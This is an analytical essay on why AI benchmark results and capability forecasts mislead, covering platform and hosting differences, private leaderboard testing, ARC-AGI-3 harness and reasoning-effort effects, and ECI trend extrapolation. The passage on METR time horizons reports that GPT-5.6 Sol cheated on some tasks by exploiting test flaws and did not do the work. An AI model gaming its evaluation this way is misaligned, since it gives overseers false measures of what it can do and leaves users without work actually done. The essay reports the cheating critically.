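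The 3.4-point gap between APIs and chatbots, by contrast, is an average in which gains and losses cancel. Ignoring the signs of the differences, as the 4.5-point figure does, makes the gap about 3.7 points. The comparison works better for GPT-5.4 Thinking alone, because the API scored higher on all nine tests, so the average gap is 5.0 points with or without signs. This supports the more modest claim that switching platforms can change scores by about as much as switching between two closely related models.

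This comparison doesn't support a claim about model generations in general. The two models aren't consecutive releases of one product, since OpenAI never released a GPT-5.4 Instant. Most of these tests are also close to saturated.

Another limit of the audit is that outsiders can't tell which snapshot produces each chatbot answer, because developers don't disclose it. The researchers matched names and documentation as closely as they could, but for five of the seven systems the API name had no date. Some of the gap may therefore come from developers using the same name for different weights, rather than from the chatbot software.

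### Hosting companies and open weights

This uncertainty also applies to open-weight models when a hosting company runs them. Anyone can download the weights and check them, but many developers access the model through a hosting company's paid API instead, and how the company runs the model isn't public.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied 29 services that host AI models in the last quarter of 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. List prices tended to be close to those of the model's developer, but speed, maximum prompt length and error handling varied more. By choosing among hosts, a user could have run DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% faster on average than through its developer's own service, or cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 38%. The researchers work for a company that chooses hosts for customers, so they have a commercial interest in showing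 that the choice matters.

A host's speed can affect scores on tests with a time limit, such as OpenAI's ExploitGym runs. If a task takes 60,000 tokens, a host producing 50 tokens a second needs 20 minutes, while one that is 90% faster needs about ten and a half. With a 15-minute limit, the same weights would fail on the slower host but could pass on the faster one.

Failed requests can also make a model look less capable than it is. Li and colleagues note that a host may nominally support a standard API and still return empty error messages or the wrong status codes. If 3% of requests failed this way and the scoring program counted them as wrong answers, a model that should score 80% would get 77.6%.

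Quantization is the most direct threat to accuracy. It stores a model's weights with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and is cheaper to run, but its answers can change. Li and colleagues measured speed, price and compatibility but not answer quality, and they warn that their results don't show that a cheaper or faster host is equally good.

Model Equality Testing is a method for checking whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. If a model's weights are open, a tester can run the original and compare its answers with those from the host's version. Small losses in accuracy still take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 90% to 88%, a tester would need roughly 3,800 questions for each version if the two sets were independent. A tester using only 200 questions would usually miss it.

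Benchmark rankings often compare models run on different hosts without separating the host's effect from the model's. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) scored 18 models on how repetitive and formulaic their writing was. It used the developer's API for eleven models, resellers for six and a custom connection for one. The best-scoring model, Kimi K2.6 (21.1), and the worst, Mistral Large (40.6), were both accessed through resellers.

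Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that resellers can differ from developers in quantization, default settings and treatment of system prompts, but they didn't check for such differences. The gap of almost 20 points may well be mostly due to the models. But each score measures a model as one company served it, and the same model may write differently on another host.

### Leaderboard entries that nobody could use

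The weights in the earlier examples were available somewhere, but in April 2025 an unreleased version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well on the Arena. It was listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena added the downloadable version to the Arena and published more than 2,000 of the votes.

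Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview that Willison quotes that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of the Arena. He said the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower. Comparing the experimental entry with an earlier Llama would have shown a gain that no user of the downloadable version could get.

OpenAI's leaderboard entries could also be hard to match to a product. In March 2025, an updated GPT-4o took second place under the name "ChatGPT-4o-latest". Developers could call it only by that undated name, though OpenAI promised a dated version within weeks. Until then, anyone using a dated GPT-4o was using a different model from the one that ranked second.

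#### Choosing the best of many private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the main Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and that Google tested 10 between January and March. Companies could test versions anonymously and didn't have to publish the scores of those they chose not to release.

The paper argues that this inflates ratings. Suppose a company enters several copies of the same model. Their true strength is identical, but each gets a slightly different rating because different people vote on it. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of N ratings will on average exceed the true one by

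$$\text{bias}=s\times e_N,$$

where e<sub>N</sub> is about 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With s at 6 points, which is roughly what 3,000 votes give, the best of ten copies would look about 9 points better than it is.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to a leaderboard. One got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

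LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in their ratings could be due to chance. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from such chance differences.

LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the benefit. It calculates a gain of about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the roughly 13 points that the formula gives when the spread, s, is 6. Singh and colleagues report about 100 points from only 10 versions in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. Those figures require s to be about 65 and 27, respectively. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, which is a strong objection because the result depends almost entirely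 on the spread.

Scores can differ widely if the versions really differ, as the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B may have. In that case, the company has found a version that voters prefer, and its advantage won't disappear as more votes come in. LMArena considers this a proper use of the leaderboard because it helps companies find their best models. But the version voters prefer is the best one only if their preferences match what users need. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) notes that Arena voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. Meta's experimental Maverick shows that a company can tune one version for such preferences and release a different one.

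Singh and colleagues also increased the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The experiment still suggests that a gain on Arena-style questions may not be a gain in general ability.

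Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. LMArena depends on public trust in its ratings. It says it published its rules for private testing in March 2024 and any developer may enter several versions, whereas the paper describes a policy known to only a few companies. The count of 27 Meta entries doesn't depend on which account is right, and LMArena didn't contest it in its reply.

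Private testing may also explain some rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini took first place on the 14th, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini regained the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues think Google is unlikely to have developed a new model in a week and more likely to have been testing several at once. Changes like these are weak evidence of how fast capability was rising.

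If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena has promised to mark the released model's rating as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Fresh votes should remove most of the benefit of a lucky rating, but not the benefit of tuning for the Arena. Willison wants each top entry to list how many versions the company tried and what the others scored, which would show readers whether the high rating was typical of them.

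## How the harness and reasoning effort change a score

A tester who has the right snapshot and a direct connection to it still has to choose a harness and a reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's collection of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on those two choices. They also account for a large part of the most widely quoted gain between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

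### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a model

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the games, each shown on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block move, guess that the block has to reach a gap, and discover a level later that the gap opens only after something else happens. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

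The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a small bonus for beating the person. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. At five times as many it would get 4%, and ARC Prize ends the attempt there. Later levels count for more than early ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points.

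ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games because it kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. A typical person would score much lower. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What the model remembers between actions

A game can take hundreds of actions, and the model has to remember what it has learned. The harness determines how much of this information the model receives on each turn. ARC Prize originally told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The reply included the visible text but not the private reasoning before it.

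GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under these conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (late July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

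The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 grids fit. On one of the public games, people need about 50 actions for the sixth level alone. A model could therefore lose the record of how a level began before finishing that level.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and it replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting the start of it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. OpenAI gives only the combined result, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed.

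Because the scoring rule is squared, the gain in score may overstate how much Sol's play improved. If Sol had completed the same levels both times, it would have needed only 41% fewer actions to score 2.9 times as high. But some of the gain came from finishing more levels. On one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six with OpenAI's settings.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often understood what a single action did but failed to infer a general rule from it. Weak reasoning could explain this, but a model that forgets its reasoning after each move would behave in much the same way.

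### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal, works the same for every developer's models, and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores and rounded costs on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet but has to send to developers' APIs during a test.

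| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
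| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Across effort levels, scores span 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 points, less than the value of two games, in the Provider Adapter harness. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 81 points at low effort and 36 at max effort, so no single correction would convert one harness's scores into the other's.

Effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, partly because the scores are already close to the maximum. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The scoring rule gives very little credit for beating the baseline. A harder set of games might well show a difference between low and max effort in this harness too.

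The oddest result is that Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning, a gap of almost 18 points. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so luck may have contributed, but it would typically shift the difference between two such runs by about 8 points at most, even if each game were simply won or lost. With private reasoning switched off, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it would think a little in private, and that thinking would then be lost. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and checking it would require comparing the notes from the two runs.

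Higher effort also made the tests cheaper in the Provider Adapter harness, from about $23,500 with no reasoning to about $17,300 at max effort. Thinking uses tokens, but a model that thinks more probably wastes fewer moves, and each extra move means processing the history again. Even the cheapest run cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

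### How much of the gain came from the model

Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, but many people compared them after Astra's launch. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the difference and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison without a warning.

With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37 points of the headline gain come from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter, along with a change from max to high effort. The total could also be divided differently. If Sol would have scored 30% with the Provider Adapter, for example, the harness would account for 22 points and the model for 70. ARC Prize's results list only the 7.8% for Sol, so Standard is the only harness on which we can compare both models.

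This comparison also requires the Standard harness to have stayed the same from July to September. ARC Prize's early June thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, announced new instructions that explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize made this change before it tested Sol or Astra, so the change can't explain the gain between them, though it does complicate comparisons with the spring models. OpenAI's description of the harness in July matches ARC Prize's in September, with visible notes kept and private reasoning lost. A major change between the two is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

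Sol and Astra may also have had different budgets, which is a more serious worry. Testing Claude Opus 4.8 had cost more than ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, and in the same thread ARC Prize promised a hard limit on the cost of each game. Its testing policy still caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, and the most expensive cost almost five times as much. If ARC Prize held Sol to the limit in July and then waived it for Astra, the extra spending could account for some of the 55 points.

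I still think most of the gain is real. Astra faced the same loss of memory as Sol and coped far better, partly because it took better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for each game. For example, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn and the player's position, inventory and direction. A model that compresses its plans this well loses less when the harness discards everything else.

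Even within the Standard harness, Astra's gain over Sol depends on effort. Compared with Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 55 points higher at max effort, 31 at medium and 10 at low. Astra's lead over other developers' models also varies with effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model at high effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test. Astra leads it by 33 points at max effort and 25 at high. The comparison at high effort is better, although two developers' "high" settings may not involve the same amount of thinking.

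ARC Prize's *Results* table lists every ARC-AGI-3 score in one column without naming the harness. In November 2026 it listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, GPT-6 at 99.95%, GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Without knowing the harness, we can't tell how much of the rise since July comes from better models. The top scores are also now too close to the maximum to distinguish the leading models from one another.

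### Why public and semi-private scores don't mix

OpenAI's experiment used the public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games. So the jump from 7.8% to 38.3% reported in some accounts of the experiment includes a change of games as well as a change of settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. We can try to correct for this difference using Sol's two official scores. If models score a fixed 5.5 points lower on the semi-private games, Sol would get about 33% on them with OpenAI's settings and still beat Opus 5. If scores fall by a fixed proportion instead, Sol would get about 22% and lose. There is little evidence for either assumption,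 so the comparison doesn't settle which model was better.

ARC Prize has given contradictory accounts of which set is harder. In its April paper, it described the public games as "materially easier" than the private ones, but in its testing policy, as of November, it described the public games as harder and said it expected semi-private scores to be higher. Sol's results match the April description. Perhaps the stronger models of the autumn showed a different pattern. Either way, converting scores from one set to the other is unreliable.

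Another weakness of the public games is that anyone can prepare for them. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that replays human moves and gets 100% on every game. ARC Prize therefore refuses to put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

### A neutral interface or the developer's own

ARC Prize originally wanted no special harness for official scores, and it had evidence for that policy. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games, so the score partly reflected the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

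Companies that build harnesses report high scores too. Strands Agents, which publishes software for building AI agents, reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for its own development kit. That score would be impressive on hidden games, but on the public ones it would be very weak evidence of ability, because a replay program can do as well.

Strands Agents' harness builds on PRO-LONG, a research project that stores the history in an external log and fetches only the relevant parts. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG and let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since its human testers had neither a scratch pad nor a way to run code.

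OpenAI's two settings are harder to judge because nobody designed them for ARC-AGI-3. In his reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that every API customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different developers might make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

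ARC Prize still argues for the Standard harness as well, because it gives every model the same information through the same interface and requires each to select what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends comparing models with tests that use its production settings, because these match how people use the models. It trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing that reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

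I find OpenAI more convincing about what its customers get. Someone who builds a product on GPT-5.6 Sol has no reason to delete its reasoning after every step, so the 7.8% is a poor guide to how well the product would work. The Standard harness also affects models unequally, even though it is the same for all of them. Deleting the reasoning lowers a model's score a lot if its plans are only there, but little if it writes long visible notes. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had.

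But OpenAI's recommendation would be a bad rule for measuring progress between generations. If each model runs with its developer's latest memory features, an improvement in those features will look like an improvement in the model. Customers may not mind, since they get both, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the new weights can do or to compare them with an older model that has never run with the new features.

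ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness tests how models compare when they have to manage their own notes, and the Provider Adapter tests how well each model does with the memory its developer built for it. Either can give a fair comparison between two generations if both models use it. If a 2026 model uses the Provider Adapter and its predecessor uses the Standard harness, the difference in their scores reflects the change of harness as well as the change of model.

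### Effort and scoring rules on other tests

Reasoning effort also changes scores on indexes that combine many tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its strongest setting and 35 at a weaker one, with the same weights. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index only at max effort.

This makes it risky to compare an old model's default setting with a new model's best one. If Opus 5.5's successor scored 58 at a setting comparable to the one where Opus 5.5 got 35, that would be a very large improvement, but it would look like none when compared with Opus 5.5's best score. Comparing settings with the same name helps, though a developer can change how much thinking "high" allows.

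A score can change even when the model, the harness and the answers stay the same. METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The three differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Counting those runs as failures gives 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

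A decision about marking makes the longest horizon at least 24 times the shortest, a gap almost as large as the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Epoch put at 25 times. Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, if its horizon were 11.3 hours, and more than four doublings ahead if it were 270 hours. The two longer figures are also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks accurate.

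For someone who needs the work done, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures, because a model that cheats doesn't complete the task. That figure may still understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to find out.

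## Forecasting the next capability step

At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a record-setting model released 90 days after GPT-6 Astra should score about 3.5 points higher, and one released a year after it about 14 points higher. The 90-day gain is about as large as the error in a single model's score, so forecasters can learn little from the next record about whether progress is speeding up, and much more from a year of records.

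A forecast of this kind takes six steps:

1. State the quantity and the date.
2. Fix the snapshot, platform, harness and reasoning effort.
3. Fit a line to the frontier and read off its rate.
4. Add measurement error and uncertainty about release dates.
5. Allow for a change in the rate.
6. Convert the result into a score on the benchmark of interest.

### Saying what the forecast is about

"The next model" could mean the next one to set a record, OpenAI's next release, or the next model at the same price. Their scores can differ by more than the expected gain. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, released on the same day, scored nearly 5 points apart. Epoch's trend line runs only through record-setting models, so it can't be used to forecast the score of a cheaper tier.

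Progress also varies by subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, one point below the score on a later Epoch page, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. If a point means the same on both scales, that six-point gap equals about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points below Astra overall but three points above it in software engineering. A forecast about "AI capability" could therefore be right about mathematics but wrong about software engineering.

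Test conditions can make even a precise forecast hard to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

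If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could be anywhere from 46% to 54%, and Astra's lead anywhere from 2 to 9 points. Someone who had predicted a 3-point lead couldn't tell whether they were right.

### From GPT-6 Astra to the next record

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 and came out on 3 September 2026. The expected gain over the next 90 days is

$$14\times\tfrac{90}{365}\approx 3.5\text{ points},$$

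which gives 170.5 in early December. The same calculation gives 181 for September 2027.

Starting from Astra's score assumes that none of its lead over the trend was luck. Epoch AI's line, which excludes Astra, reaches only 168.8 in early December. The choice of starting point changes the forecast by 1.7 points, or half the expected step. Epoch's 90% band for that date runs from 165.2 to 175.0. A model at the bottom of the band would score below Astra and so wouldn't set a record.

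Measurement error is larger still. Recent leading models have 90% intervals that extend about 3 points either side of the score. If the errors in two such scores are independent and the new model is really 3.5 points better, the measured 90-day step should fall between about −1 and 8 points 90% of the time. The new model would score lower than the old one in about one comparison in ten.

That error estimate may be too pessimistic, because models that take the same tests share some of their errors. The thirteen records up to June 2026 had a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points around the line, which suggests an error of about 2.7 points on a step between two of them. But even this smaller error would easily hide a slowdown to half the pace over 90 days, when the expected gain would be 1.7 points instead of 3.5. After a year, the expected gain would be 7 points instead of 14, a difference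 large enough to detect even with the larger error.

Scores from Epoch's September table show the same pattern within two model families.

| Step | Days between releases | Expected gain at 14 points a year | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 98 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 28 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 73 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
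| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 70 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 57 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 336 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 | 242 | 9.3 | 11.6 |

Over eight to eleven months, the forecast was off by about 2 points on a gain of around 11, but over one release it was sometimes off by more than the expected gain.

The table also shows that version numbers add little to a forecast. Gains from version increases of 0.1 ranged from −0.4 to 5.0 points, and the gain from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, the step to a new whole number, fell inside that range. Forecasters can use a tier name to identify which product a forecast covers, but not to predict how much better that product will be.

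Uncertain release dates make the next step harder to forecast. Between September 2024 and June 2026, new records came 16 to 104 days apart. At 14 points a year, those gaps correspond to gains of 0.6 and 4.0 points. Forecasting the frontier on a fixed date is therefore safer than forecasting "the next model". For 1 January 2027, Epoch's line gives 170, with a 90% band from 166 to 176.

### If the pace changes

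A straight-line forecast doesn't account for what drives progress. Ho and colleagues mention that the slope could change if growth in training compute slows or if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

Their paper offers a rough way to estimate the effect of a compute slowdown. It models capability C as

$$C=k\log F+b,$$

where F is training compute and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, whose training methods were otherwise the same. Their average of 0.168 means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or 9 ECI points. Better algorithms added about 0.3 units a year on top of that.

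In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier gained 0.55 units a year. Subtracting the contribution of algorithms leaves 0.25 for compute, which corresponds to training runs growing about four and a half times a year. If compute only doubled each year, the total gain would fall by a quarter, which would lower Epoch's rate from 14 points a year to 10.5. This is a loose estimate, because Ho and colleagues put the contribution of algorithms between 0.1 and 0.5 units, and the Llama models they used predate reasoning models.

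A better estimate would need compute and capability figures for the same recent models. Costa found both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven of 62 systems. All 19 closed systems without a compute figure have a time horizon, so the number of usable systems would rise to 26 if their developers disclosed compute figures. METR could add up to 35 more by testing the open-weight models, which all have compute estimates.

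It would be risky to assume that the missing systems resemble the others because, as Costa points out, disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the weights are public. The seven systems include no release from 2026, so they couldn't show a change that year in how capability depends on compute.

Without those data, the practical option is to work out several cases. All of these start from Astra's 167.

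| Pace after September 2026 | Points a year | ECI after 90 days | ECI after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows to a doubling each year | 10.5 | 169.6 | 177.5 |
| No change | 14 | 170.5 | 181 |
| Progress doubles in speed | 28 | 173.9 | 195 |
| One-off jump of 4.7 points, then no change | 14 | 175.2 | 185.7 |

The 4.7-point jump is the gap between Epoch's two lines when reasoning models arrived. After 90 days, a jump of that size would look much like a doubling of the pace, and telling the two apart would take most of a year. The distinction matters a lot for forecasts because only a faster pace would keep adding extra gains.

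### Turning index points into a test score

People usually want to know whether a model will solve a certain kind of problem, not what it will score on the ECI. Epoch AI's charts convert ECI scores into expected benchmark scores, but the same ECI gain can raise those scores by very different amounts, depending on how steep each benchmark's curve is.

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, for example, uses an older edition of the index and lists GPT-5 nano at high effort with an ECI of 138.81 and a FrontierMath score of 8%. GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of 141.96 and scores 19%. The ECI difference of about 3 points is close to the expected 90-day gain, but GPT-5 mini's FrontierMath score is more than double GPT-5 nano's. GPT-5 mini also scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a test in the style of a school mathematics contest, so no model could double its score there.

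Suppose GPT-6 Astra scores 50% on a test with a curve as steep as the one fitted earlier to FrontierMath's hardest problems. A model 3.5 points higher should score 76%, but the measured step could be anywhere from −1 to 8 points, which puts the predicted score anywhere from 42% to 94%. With a curve half as steep, the central prediction is 64% and the range is 46% to 79%. A year's gain of 14 points would give 99% on the steep curve and 91% on the shallow one. Forecasting the next release's score on a steep test is therefore nearly useless, though forecasting a year ahead is fairly safe.

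A forecast also has to specify the harness. thezvi quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which were 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so the gain between the two models was 7.6 points with the Standard harness and 1.4 with the Provider Adapter. A forecast of the score alone would have missed the larger change with the Provider Adapter, which was a drop in the cost of the whole test from about $17,300 to $4,100.

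### The models of October and November

Epoch fitted its trend line to data from 1 September 2026, so every model released after that date is a fair test of it. GPT-6 Astra was about six weeks ahead of the trend, and Claude Fable 5.2 was much further ahead. Epoch's newsletter gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, and thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it.

The trend line is at 168 in mid-November, so both models were about 6 points above it, or five months ahead. The top of Epoch's 90% band rises from 173.7 on 5 November to 174.7 on 26 November, so whether a score of 174 falls within the band depends on the release day and rounding. If the trend had continued unchanged, the chance of a record that high would have been about one in twenty.

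Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's model from the same autumn, is harder to rank. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes those two models as the top of the ECI, so Carbon scored lower if Epoch had tested it by then. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 also overtook Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Carbon still led Fable on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

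METR's time horizon and ARC-AGI-3 are not much help as a second check, because the leading models had already reached the ceiling of both tests. Hindustan Times lists METR among the outside organisations that tested Fable 5.2 before its release.

The step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 looks large on individual benchmarks. Scores rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic chose to highlight these results, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

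Some of the 6 points may also come from a shift in the index's scale. Epoch rebuilt the index after fitting the line, as Barry describes. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.06 in the September table and 162 in Lee's analysis of Astra. If the top of the scale moved up by one or two points, Fable 5.2 was only four or five points ahead of the trend. A shift is still possible even though two models reached 174, because it would lift both scores. Comparing Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra in the same edition would test this.

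Even a correct ECI forecast would not show how useful the new models are. Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Wrong trend or wrong comparison

When a forecast misses, the cause could be the trend, the test or luck:

$$\text{miss}=(\text{true rate}-\text{assumed rate})\times\text{time}+\text{change in test conditions}+\text{measurement error}.$$

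If a forecast assumes the wrong rate of improvement, its error grows over time, whereas a single change in test conditions adds roughly the same error to every later comparison. Checking the forecast several times helps distinguish the two by showing whether the error is growing.

The best-documented miss was an error in the predicted trend. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier line from the models available at the start of September 2024 and compared it with actual progress over the following year. The line was too low, probably because reasoning models arrived that month. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the date as close to a worst case for their method.

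The size of the shortfall, which they call slight, depends on which earlier rate a forecaster would have used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record of 130 in June 2024. At 8.3 points a year, Epoch's later estimate for the period before April 2024, the frontier would have reached about 139 fourteen months later, when GPT-5 came out with 150. The forecast would have been more than 10 points too low. Better testing would not have prevented this error, since the trend line was accurate for the models that existed.

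Ho and colleagues also made a real forecast in the autumn of 2025. Their rate of 0.55 units a year equals about 12.5 ECI points. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, that rate gives 163.4 on GPT-6 Astra's release date and 166 on GPT-6.2 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which was 3.6 points above the forecast, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 points above it. A true rate of 14 points a year would explain only about 2 points of the gap by November. The gap more than doubled in eleven weeks, so either the pace rose sharply in the autumn or some of the difference comes from the new edition of the index.

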